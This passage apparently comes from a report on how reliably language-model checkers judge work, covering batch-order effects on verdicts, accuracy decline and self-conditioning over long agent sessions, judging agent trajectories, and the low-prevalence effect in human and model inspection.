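- **Stars:** the model predicted a review's star rating from its text. The decision was whether the rating was at least four stars.

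Five open-weight models judged every item alone and in three random sets of 25-item batches. The models were all small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

The earlier figure of 11% to 22% of decisions changing in a new random batch is for the harm and grading tasks. Any change to a prompt changes some verdicts, so Xie and Alanwar also tried renaming the items' identifiers and rewording the instructions. For each model and task, whichever of these two edits had the larger effect changed only 4% to 8% of decisions. Numerical noise changed about 2% at most.

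In one example, a student's answer, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", matched the reference answer. A model marked it correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two random batches and correct in a third. The model gave each verdict at least 85% probability.

As noted earlier, batching barely changed discrimination. Xie and Alanwar measured it with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive item, such as a hateful comment, above a randomly chosen negative one. Batching would therefore probably have passed a check of average performance.

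### How verdicts flip while accuracy stays the same

The table shows how this can happen when an agent checks the same ten citations in two different batches.

| Citation | Truth | Verdict in batch A | Verdict in batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defective | Sound | Defective |
| 2 | Defective | Defective | Sound |
| 3 and 4 | Defective | Defective | Defective |
| 5 | Sound | Defective | Sound |
| 6 | Sound | Sound | Defective |
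| 7 to 10 | Sound | Sound | Sound |

The agent gets eight of the ten citations right in both batches. Each time it catches three of the four defective citations and flags one of the six sound ones, so its hit rate, false alarm rate and d′ are the same. But in the second batch it misses a different defective citation and flags a different sound one, so four of the ten verdicts change.

In general, for yes-or-no decisions:

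flip rate = (share wrong in A) + (share wrong in B) − 2 × (share wrong in both)

Here the flip rate is 20% + 20% − 0 = 40%. If the agent had made the same mistakes both times, it would be zero. By the same formula, a checker that is right 97% of the time in both batches can change at most 6% of its verdicts.

When an item's verdict flips, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the flip rate. An editor can therefore calculate a minimum error rate without knowing which citations are defective. The average flip rate on harm and grading was 14.8%, so at least 7.4% of the decisions were wrong.

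Small disturbances can also flip decisions while hardly changing the overall ranking of items. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as a hidden score compared with a threshold. If the threshold is at the median score and the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in scores, changing the batch flips 4.5% of decisions. If the batch accounts for 10%, changing it flips 14.4%. Items close to the threshold flip easily because a small change in score can move them across it.

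### Position, order and membership

A new random batch changes an item's position, its neighbours and their order. Xie and Alanwar used different conditions to separate these effects. For each condition, the table gives the share of decisions that changed, averaged across the five models on harm and grading.

| Change to the batch | Own position | Order of neighbours | Which neighbours | Decisions changed |
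|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neighbours only | Same | New | Same | 10.8% |
| Shuffle the whole batch | New | New | Same | 13.6% |
| Bring in new neighbours | Same | New | New | 13.1% |
| New random batch | New | New | New | 14.8% |

Shuffling the whole batch changes everything except membership, meaning which neighbours the item has, so the 1.2-point difference between 13.6% and 14.8% comes from membership. The 1.7-point difference between 13.1% and 14.8% comes from the item's own position. Of the remaining 11.9 points, 10.8 come from the order of the neighbours and about one from the way position and membership combine.

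Batch membership, meaning which other items an item is checked with, matters somewhat more on the scale of hidden scores. In Xie and Alanwar's most precise estimates, membership accounts for 11% to 22% of the difference between batches. Reordering a batch can average out the effects of position and order, but it doesn't remove the effect of membership because the item keeps the same neighbours.

Shuffling the other items in a batch can change an item's verdict even when the item itself stays in the same position. If it stays twelfth, for example, different items come before it, so the model has written different verdicts by the time it gets there. Results for the first item give some support to this explanation. The model writes that verdict before any other, and reordering the item's neighbours changed only 4.0% of decisions on it, compared with about 10% to 12% at the other positions tested.

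### The neighbours' texts and the earlier verdicts

Neighbours could influence a verdict through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already given them. Xie and Alanwar separated these two effects by stopping the model just before it wrote the verdict on a chosen item, editing what came before, and recording the new verdict. They tested 200 items per task, at the middle and the end of a batch. When they edited nothing, the method reproduced the original verdict 97.8% to 99.5% of the time on the harm and grading tasks. The table gives the range across models on those two tasks.

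| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts taken from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts taken from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both taken from another batch | 9–22% |
| Model's own earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the model gave to the same items alone | 2–12% |

Both the texts in the batch and the model's earlier verdicts therefore affect how it marks an item. A model that has marked the first eleven answers too harshly may mark the twelfth differently than if it had marked them fairly, even if the rest of the prompt is the same.

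Swapping only the texts or only the verdicts probably overstates how much each contributes separately. When only the verdicts are swapped, they no longer fit the texts beside them, and this mismatch may itself disrupt the model's decisions. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, swapping both changed fewer decisions than swapping either alone.

### Easy items, larger models and smaller batches

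Moving reviews to a new batch changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions on star ratings. The models were much better at this task, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two. The rating itself changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, but usually to an adjacent rating on the same side of the threshold, such as from five stars to four.

Checking whether a cited paper exists should be more like the star task, because a database search usually settles it. Judging whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it is more like grading a student's answer. The model's confidence only partly predicts which verdicts will change in a new batch. On the harm and grading tasks, new batches changed 14% to 38% of the decisions the model had been unsure about when it saw the item alone, but also 6% to 21% of those it had been sure about.

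Larger models did somewhat better. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on harm and grading. But size helps less with batching than with trivial changes to the prompt. In an earlier test on harmful comments, renaming the identifiers changed 24.2% of decisions for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 1.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version, while batching changed 12.8% of the 8-billion-parameter model's decisions.

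Smaller batches also help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of the model's decisions on harm and grading differed from those it made on single items, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items per prompt.

Xie and Alanwar did not test any leading commercial models in their main experiment. They had first noticed the effect in a closed moderation model for Chinese comments. Judging comments in batches of 16 changed 9% to 11% of its decisions, while repeating the same batches changed less than 2%. Models that score documents for ranking have the same problem. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compared five trained scorers that ranked passages almost equally well. When the researchers reordered the candidates, the sets of passages that passed a fixed score threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets.

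### Shifts in readiness to flag

Some models flag far fewer items in batches than one at a time, whereas random changes in verdicts would leave the total about the same. In Xie and Alanwar's harm task, Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it saw them one at a time and 31% in batches of 25. Granite went from 59% to 43%, while GLM-4 stayed at 48%. Flag rates also fell by 9 to 17 points for three of the four larger models. AUROC does not detect such a shift because it does not depend on the threshold.

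Batching can also make a model stricter. Qwen3-4B accepted 43% of student answers as correct when it saw them alone but only 34% in batches. Resetting the threshold would undo only some of the changes. After Xie and Alanwar averaged out much of the random variation, the shift in strictness explained only about half of the remaining disagreement with single-item verdicts, even for Gemma-4 and Granite on harm.

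The small judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* became more lenient. If each unmet criterion counts as a defect, it missed more defects and raised fewer false alarms. The mammography studies found that human experts also flag less as a session goes on, but the judge's shift was already present in the first fifth of the list. A model has the whole batch in its context before it writes anything, so its threshold for flagging a defect can shift before its first verdict.

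Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found that whether batching leads a model to include more or fewer abstracts can depend on the mix of items. Two models screened abstracts for five software-engineering reviews, one at a time and in batches of 20. Batching changed 1.3% to 26.7% of decisions. The table shows the net change, in percentage points, in the share of abstracts each model included.

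| Relevant abstracts in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more abstracts when few were relevant and far fewer when about half were. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model judging 20 abstracts together may move towards including an intermediate share of them. Only one of the five reviews had a balanced mix, so something else about that review could have caused the drop.

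In the review with 3.5% relevant abstracts, Llama included 101 abstracts that it had excluded when it saw them alone. Of these, 29 were relevant and 72 were not. It also excluded 13 relevant abstracts that it had included when it saw them alone. Although these 85 decisions got worse, the score that Hida and colleagues used rose from 0.37 to 0.46, because it gives more weight to finding relevant abstracts than to avoiding false alarms.

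### Sequence effects in people

People's verdicts also depend on neighbouring items. The psychologist Allen Parducci described one such effect in a 1965 paper. In his range-frequency model, people sorting items into categories judge each item against the range they have seen, and they tend to use each category about equally often. The same mark on a metal part might therefore seem serious among faint scratches and minor among deep cracks. The tendency to use categories equally resembles the shift that Hida and colleagues found in Llama, but the causes may differ.

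In a 2024 study of threshold priming, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, researchers found a related effect in language models. They placed either relevant or irrelevant documents before the ones to be judged and found contrast effects, in which a document's rating moves away from the ratings of the documents before it.

Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) studied sequences of decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. They found that a decision one way made the opposite decision more likely next time, whatever the merits of the case. They link this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. The food-safety inspectors described earlier showed the opposite tendency, citing more violations after visiting an establishment with poor compliance.

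These effects would have opposite results on a long list with few defects. After 30 sound citations in a row, a checker who avoids streaks will be more ready to flag the next one, but a checker who has learned to expect sound citations will be less ready. The percentages from Xie and Alanwar's edits count changes in both directions, so they do not show which kind of checker a model resembles.

Fatigue builds up with time on task, so it should make verdicts on late items less accurate on average, whereas a sequence effect can appear at the second item and need not grow after that. In a randomly ordered list, a sequence effect can distort many verdicts while leaving accuracy about the same at every position. Reshuffling the list would change which items it affects, but not how many on average.

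An experimenter can separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its neighbours by keeping the position fixed and changing what came before it. With people, this means giving different inspectors different sequences. With a model, Xie and Alanwar changed only the earlier verdicts in the prompt. The chosen item stayed in the same place after the same amount of text, so neither its position nor the context length can explain why its verdict changed.

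## How accuracy changes over long agent sessions

An agent that looks up citations one at a time accumulates search results and verdicts as it goes, unlike a model that gets a whole batch in one prompt. By citation 190, the agent is at the end of a long session.

A checker can also start fresh and read a long record of another agent's work. For example, an editor might give a new agent the full record of those 190 checks and ask which steps were wrong. Unlike an agent in a long session, this checker has no earlier answers of its own that could mislead it. People often confuse the two situations because both involve a long context.

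Nearly all the research on long sessions tests models on carrying out a task, such as keeping a running total, rather than on checking work. Research on long records does test checking, but the judges start fresh on each record. No study in either group scores a checker's verdicts throughout its own long session, so any prediction about accuracy at citation 190 has to rely on studies of models doing other work.

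### Constant and rising error

If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. The logarithm of that chance is n × ln(p), so plotting it against n gives a straight line. At a constant error rate, a model that completes 90% of its 50-step runs without a mistake should complete 81% of its 100-step runs and 66% of its 200-step runs. If it completes only 40% of the 200-step runs, the line bends downwards, which means that steps in longer runs go wrong more often.

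A mixture of easy and hard runs bends the line the other way, so it can't produce this bend. If half the runs have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 10%, about 31% of 50-step runs succeed. A constant error rate that gave the same result at 50 steps would give 9% at 100 steps, but the mixture gives 18%, because almost all the runs that get through the first 50 steps without an error are easy ones.

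*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to five leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without tools, the models had to shift every letter in a string one place along the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as right only if every position was right.

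The results ruled out a constant error rate in all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed on longer ones, a pattern Hou and colleagues call an accuracy cliff. The drop came at between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and the task, so the models were far from filling their context windows.

Hou and colleagues use a formula in which each extra step in the string multiplies the error rate per step by a constant factor, which ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. With a factor of 1.01, that rate is 2.7 times as high in a string of 200 steps as in a string of 100. Three other curves fitted the data about as well, so the experiment shows that the line bends but doesn't establish its exact shape.

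Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. But they scored only whole answers, so they can't distinguish this from the possibility that every step, including the first, is harder in a longer string. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so a test on strings of 100 letters required about 1,000 letters of output, and the models may sometimes have lost their place.

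On *LongProc*, the test of long structured outputs, some models' scores also fall faster than they would if the error rate per token stayed constant. The table shows how often three models correctly traced an entire route through a list of cities. The last column predicts each model's score on the longest routes from its score on the shortest ones, assuming a constant error rate per token.

| Model | 500 tokens of output | 2,000 tokens | 5,800 tokens | Constant-error prediction at 5,800 |
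|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 77% | 34% | 79% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-3-70B | 95% | 90% | 31% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 96% | 81% | 70% |

Gemini did better than predicted and the other two did much worse. The predictions are rough, because Ye and colleagues tested only 100 routes at each length. If GPT-4o's true success rate on the shortest routes was 95%, its predicted rate falls from 79% to 55%. The longer routes also came with a longer list of connections to search, about 12,000 tokens compared with 1,200, so each step was probably harder.

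The scores for individual rows fell too. When GPT-4o copied data from web pages into tables, its F1 score was 87 for the shortest tables, 76 for medium ones and 66 for the longest. But the tables came from different pages, so the longer ones may have been harder.

### Length and earlier mistakes

A model may do worse late in a session because there is more text or because the text contains the model's own mistakes. Ye and colleagues removed the second cause. They divided the longest outputs into quarters, gave models the correct text for all the earlier quarters, and scored the quarter that the model wrote next. Accuracy was still lower in the later quarters on both tasks they analysed, so something about the position or the amount of text must have caused the decline.

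Sinha and colleagues measured both causes in their running-sum experiment. On each turn, the models had to look up one number and add it to the total, without writing out any reasoning.

All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the session went on, so a constant error rate does not explain the result.

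The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to control how many were wrong. When none were wrong, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length itself had an effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 under the same condition. But when the researchers added errors to the earlier answers, these large models also became less accurate, and more so as the share of errors rose.

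A model makes more mistakes after seeing its own mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a string of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples to imitate, which may be why larger models don't lose it.

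Prompting ordinary models to reason in writing before answering did not remove the effect. But Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason did not show it. With reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. Another is that their reasoning from earlier turns is removed from the context, so they work out each turn afresh. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the history also helped models without reasoning.

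Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single reply. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Newer models have since replaced all three.

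These findings suggest that self-conditioning is a smaller risk for an agent built on a model trained to reason in this way. A checker with 97% accuracy also has only 3% wrong verdicts in its context, whereas the largest effects in the experiment came from histories with many more errors. A wrong verdict of "sound" also looks the same as a correct one unless the search results next to it contradict it.

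Still, checkers do respond to their earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar found this by lowering all of those verdicts by one level. Their experiment used small models and a single prompt, and the errors it introduced all went in the same direction, which ordinary mistakes might not do.

### Keeping the conversation history

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) reports two experiments on whether a model performs worse when it keeps its whole conversation. The first experiment split 48 maths problems into pieces and gave the model one piece per turn, over four to nine turns. In the dialogue-history condition, the model saw all the user's messages and its own replies. In the fresh-prefix condition, it saw the same user messages without its replies. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

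| Model | Dialogue history | Fresh prefix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% | 21 points |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% | 10 points |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% | 29 points |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. Mistral tended to fail by repeating an earlier reply. It had correctly said on earlier turns that it needed more information, and it said so again on the last turn, when it had everything it needed. An agent that has written "sound" 150 times might likewise keep writing it, even if all 150 verdicts were right. This differs from self-conditioning because the earlier replies need not be mistakes.

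Removing the replies also shortens the context and moves the user's messages closer together, so Şenol attributes the difference to keeping the replies, but not specifically to their content.

The second experiment used 100-turn conversations about things that change, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported events and asked a question with one exact answer. One version of the model saw the full history, while the other saw only the current turn and a summary of the current state, which a program had calculated and was always correct. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations.

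| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy also collapsed in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions do not explain the drop. After turn 20 in these conversations, accuracy was 10% to 14% with the full history, compared with 82% to 86% with the summary.

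But a model with the full history had more work to do as the session went on, even though the questions did not get harder. To say how many crates a warehouse holds at turn 80, it must find and combine all the earlier deliveries, transfers and corrections. A model with the summary reads the current total and applies the latest change. Şenol also scored each answer against the truth, not against the model's previous answer, so one early mistake could make many later answers wrong. The summary shortened the context, removed the model's replies and supplied the correct total all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes.

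The result therefore applies most directly to checks that depend on a running state, such as verifying each ledger entry against the previous balance. Most citation checks need no such state, because the agent can judge each citation from the citation itself and the search results for it. Checking for duplicate references is an exception.

As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, repeated samples of its replies became slightly more alike, and a measure of their logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model can reason consistently from a wrong total, so an editor who looked only for confused or contradictory replies would probably miss the decline.

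Even when the right answers are known, a fall in accuracy can be hard to detect from a small number of answers. Şenol calculates that if accuracy starts at 80%, a single look at 20 answers reliably detects only a fall of at least 24 percentage points. A fall from 80% to 70% would usually go unnoticed in one session, although it would increase the number of mistakes by half.

All the models in these experiments were weak by current standards. Şenol tried to include a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions were too easy for it, so the test was not informative. It is still unknown whether stronger models would decline in the same way.

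### "Cognitive fatigue" in models

A long decline in accuracy invites comparison with a tired inspector. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use the term "cognitive fatigue" for the way a model's output deteriorates as it generates text. Their Fatigue Index combines three measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × loss of attention to the prompt + 0.35 × abnormal entropy + 0.25 × drift

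Attention is the weight the model gives to each part of the earlier text when it chooses the next token. Entropy measures how uncertain that choice is, and the index counts very low or very high entropy as abnormal. Drift is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.

The main tests used 27,405 outputs from OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022. The index correlated strongly with repetition (0.82 to 0.86) on three sets of questions. On one of those sets, it identified the most repetitive quarter of outputs with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.954 for entropy alone. Attention alone scored 0.307, worse than guessing, although it has the largest weight in the index.

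This shows that the index can detect repetitive text, but repetition is a poor measure of accuracy. Between 40% and 47% of the tokens in these outputs were repeats, a failure any reader would notice. But an agent can misjudge citation 190 in a fluent sentence. Marwah and colleagues say that the index doesn't cover factual errors or failures to follow instructions unless these involve repetition.

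Part of the rise in the index also comes from how it is measured. The total amount of attention is fixed, so the prompt's share tends to shrink as the model adds text. Repetitive text tends to have low entropy, so the index and the outcome partly measure the same thing. The index rose most sharply in the first five tokens, which is much too early for anything like tiredness.

No output was longer than 120 tokens, about the length of a single citation in the earlier example. The comparison across model sizes used nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, none of them run in long agent sessions. In human inspection, fatigue is a possible explanation for a measured decline in detection. These experiments measured no such decline, so they don't support the idea that agents tire of checking. Marwah and colleagues call the term "fatigue" an analogy and warn against taking it literally.

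### Judging the steps of a longer record

The length of an agent's trajectory can affect how accurately another agent judges it, even when the judge starts in a fresh session. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 trajectories containing 8,509 steps. Each model read a whole trajectory and labelled every step as correct, neutral or wrong in a single reply. Pairs of human experts had labelled the same steps and agreed on 89.1% of them before discussing the rest.

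The benchmark has two scores. Step accuracy is the share of steps that the model labels the same way the experts did. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the model finds the first wrong step, or correctly reports that there isn't one. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, scored 81.6% on step accuracy and 65.8% on first-error accuracy.

Fan and colleagues found that step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, and first-error accuracy 10.8 to 21.7 points lower, in the longest quarter of trajectories from each of their four sources. Gemini 3 Flash stayed relatively stable with reasoning on but got much worse without it. The researchers conclude that finding the first error is particularly sensitive to length.

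A judge whose accuracy per step never changes would produce the same pattern, because first-error accuracy, like whole-batch success, depends on many verdicts at once. To find the first error, the judge must avoid flagging every sound step before the error and then flag the error itself. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and catches 80% of the first errors it reaches, it will find a first error at step 3 in 0.95² × 0.8 = 72% of cases, and one at step 10 in 0.95⁹ × 0.8 = 50%. That 22-point drop is about as large as the worst one that Fan and colleagues found.

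Step accuracy doesn't have this problem, but the mix of correct and wrong steps changes with trajectory length. In three of the four sources, failed trajectories were longer on average than successful ones and contained far more wrong steps. Fan and colleagues examined two models' mistakes in detail and found that both were too ready to call steps correct. If a judge is right about 90% of correct steps and 60% of wrong ones, its accuracy is 86% when 15% of steps are wrong and 78% when 40% are. That drop is well within the range they report, and it happens without the judge getting worse at judging either kind of step.

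The labelling rules may add to the decline. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects it, so a judge that misses the original mistake can mislabel a whole series of steps. The judge also labels every step in one reply, so a longer record means a larger batch, which can itself affect accuracy.

The longest quarter of trajectories in each set was also long only relative to the rest of that set. In the set built from HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches, only about 7% of trajectories had eight or more steps, so many in the longest quarter had fewer than eight. In the set of customer-service conversations, the longest quarter started at around 15 steps. An agent that made two lookups for each of 200 citations would produce a trajectory of at least 400 steps.

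### When longer records seem easier to judge

An earlier study, *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), found that accuracy tended to rise with length. Models looked at screenshots of an agent's work on a website or a computer and decided whether it had completed its task, giving one verdict per trajectory instead of one per step. The table shows results averaged across three models on the computer tasks. It counts a failed run as a defect, so the hit rate is the share of failed runs that the models caught. The last two columns come from the standard signal detection formulas.

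| Steps in the run | Runs that succeeded | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 54% | 71% | 41% | 3% | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 11–20 | 20% | 59% | 49% | 3% | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 21–30 | 16% | 67% | 63% | 11% | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| More than 30 | 2% | 89% | 89% | 33% | 1.7 | −0.39 |

Accuracy was highest for the longest runs, but the models' ability to tell failed runs from successful ones hardly changed with length. In longer runs, they caught a larger share of the failures but also rejected a larger share of the successes, as would happen if they flagged long runs more readily. Doing so makes sense here, because nearly all the runs with more than 30 steps had failed.

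Most of the rise in accuracy comes from a change in the share of runs that succeeded. If 54% of the longest runs had succeeded, as in the shortest group, the same hit and false alarm rates would give an accuracy of 77% instead of 89%. An accuracy of 77% is only six points higher than that for the shortest runs.

The failures may also have been easier to recognise. Andrade and colleagues explain that long runs often come from agents that have drifted far from the task, for example by opening irrelevant applications or deleting files. That would raise the hit rate even if a given mistake were harder to find in a longer run.

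Very few long runs succeeded, so the false alarm rate for them is uncertain. The 33% rate for the longest runs comes from only about three successful runs, each judged by three models. On the website tasks, d′ was about 1.1 for runs of fewer than 20 steps and 0.7 for longer ones, but only about 11 of the longer runs succeeded. With samples this small, a real loss of discrimination could easily go undetected, and an apparent loss could be due to chance.

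The agent's strength also affects how many of its failures a judge catches. On the website tasks, a judge based on Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 42% of the failures of an agent that succeeded 31% of the time, but only 28% of the failures of one that succeeded 47% of the time. A stronger agent's mistakes are probably less obvious. If a stronger agent also finishes its tasks in fewer steps, its runs will be shorter and harder to judge, so comparing accuracy by length will make long records look easier to judge than they are.

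*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites an analysis of another set of web tasks that also found more false alarms on long runs. Three judges wrongly rejected 12% to 16% of successful runs in the shortest third of trajectories, and 52% to 82% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length alone caused the change. For example, the longest third included runs that had reached a step limit, which could make a successful run look unfinished.

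Even if length doesn't cause the differences in these comparisons, an editor who measures a judge's error rates on short trajectories can't assume that they apply to long ones, or to another agent that works differently. In the analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, correcting an agent's success rate with error rates measured on other agents produced estimates from 19 points too low to 10 points too high.

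An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by planting the same mistake in the same trajectory and adding different numbers of harmless steps around it. The judge would give verdicts only on the planted mistake and the same few correct steps each time, so the number of items judged would stay constant. The agent's ability, the difficulty of the mistake and the share of wrong steps among those judged would also stay the same, so any change in accuracy would come from the length of the record.

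## What happens when defects are rare

Long batches of work usually contain few defects. Suppose developers test an agent on lists of 20 citations, five of them defective, and then give it a real bibliography of 200 with only four defective. If the agent caught nearly all the planted defects but misses two of the four real ones, the cause could be the length of the list or the rarity of the defects. (With only four defects, it could also be chance.)

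To separate the effects of length and rarity, the developers would need to test lists of 20 and 200 citations, with either 5% or 25% of the citations defective at each length. If length matters, agents should miss a larger share of the defects in the longer lists when prevalence is the same. If rarity matters, they should miss a larger share at 5% than at 25% when the lists are the same length.

The effect of rarity can also look like an effect of time, because people may flag fewer items as they learn during a session how rare the targets are. An agent in a long session might do the same. An agent that checks each citation in a separate call sees no other items, so it can learn how rare defects are only from its instructions.

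### Why most flags can be false

When defects are rarer, the results of a check change even if the checker works as before. The table shows the results for an agent that checks 1,000 citations with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

| | 1% defective | 20% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective citations | 10 | 200 |
| Defects caught | 8 | 160 |
| Defects missed | 2 | 40 |
| Sound citations flagged | 49.5 | 40 |
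| Share of flags that are false | 86% | 20% |

At 1% prevalence, an editor has to check about seven flagged citations to find one real defect. The F1 score falls from 0.80 to 0.24, although the agent separates good citations from bad equally well in both lists. Comparing F1 scores between a test list with many defects and a real list with few would therefore make the agent look much worse on the real list.

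An editor who tires of false flags might tell the agent to flag a citation only when it is more certain. If the agent's ability to tell defective citations from sound ones stays the same and its false alarm rate drops to 0.2%, it will flag only two sound citations, but its hit rate will fall to about 35%. Rare defects can therefore lead to more misses because of how the editor reacts, even if they have no direct effect on the agent.

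In *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026), five models screened 500 abstracts, of which eight (1.6%) were relevant. The table shows four of the models, with counts calculated from the reported rates. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the same scores as GPT-4.1.

| Model | Relevant abstracts included (of 8) | Irrelevant abstracts included (of 492) | Share of inclusions that were wrong | Accuracy |
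|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 8 | 149 | 95% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 70 | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 61 | 90% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 10 | 77% | 97% |

DeepSeek had the highest accuracy but missed five of the eight relevant abstracts. A program that excluded every abstract would have been 98.4% accurate. The study did not vary how rare relevant abstracts were, so it can't show whether rarity made any of these models miss a larger share of them.

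### The prevalence effect in people

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images for a target. When the share of images containing the target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Later experiments found it in searches of baggage X-rays, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

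Training does not remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and airport security officers show it too. Their targets are much rarer than those in most experiments. For example, the paper puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 0.115%.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures alone don't show that rarity caused the misses, because they come without miss rates for the same people looking for the same targets when those targets were more common.

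*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1% to 30% and one of 40% to 60%. People's criterion was much stricter at low prevalence, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their discrimination was only 0.13 standard deviations lower, with an interval from 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

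The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report more extreme shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the studies behind them didn't report enough data.

### Defect rates in factories

Industrial researchers had studied the same question decades earlier. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) reviews their work. In 1968, Harris gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task, using four defect rates. Inspectors caught a smaller share of the defects when the rate was lower. Baker and Schuck reanalysed the results in 1975, found no significant difference in d′, and concluded that accuracy had not changed. Embrey points out that both conclusions can be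 right, because a stricter criterion for calling an item defective reduces the share of defects caught without lowering d′. However, Baker and Schuck had not checked whether the data fitted the standard formula.

Fox and Haslegrave (1969) studied people inspecting screws in a factory. When the screws lay still, the chance of catching a defect rose linearly with the defect rate. When the screws moved past on a conveyor at 52 feet a minute, the defect rate made no significant difference. Embrey suggests that the speed of the belt outweighed the effect. But in a simulated inspection of ball bearings, the defect rate had an effect only at a fast pace of 240 items a minute, so pace alone doesn't explain when rarity matters.

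Drury and Addison analysed ten months of records from a glassworks in *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973). Special examiners rechecked samples of the items that inspectors had accepted and rejected, so the researchers could estimate how often inspectors accepted faulty items and rejected good ones. As the quality of the incoming glass improved, the inspectors caught a smaller share of the faults. Drury and Addison concluded that the inspectors were trying to keep the percentage of faulty items leaving the factory constant.

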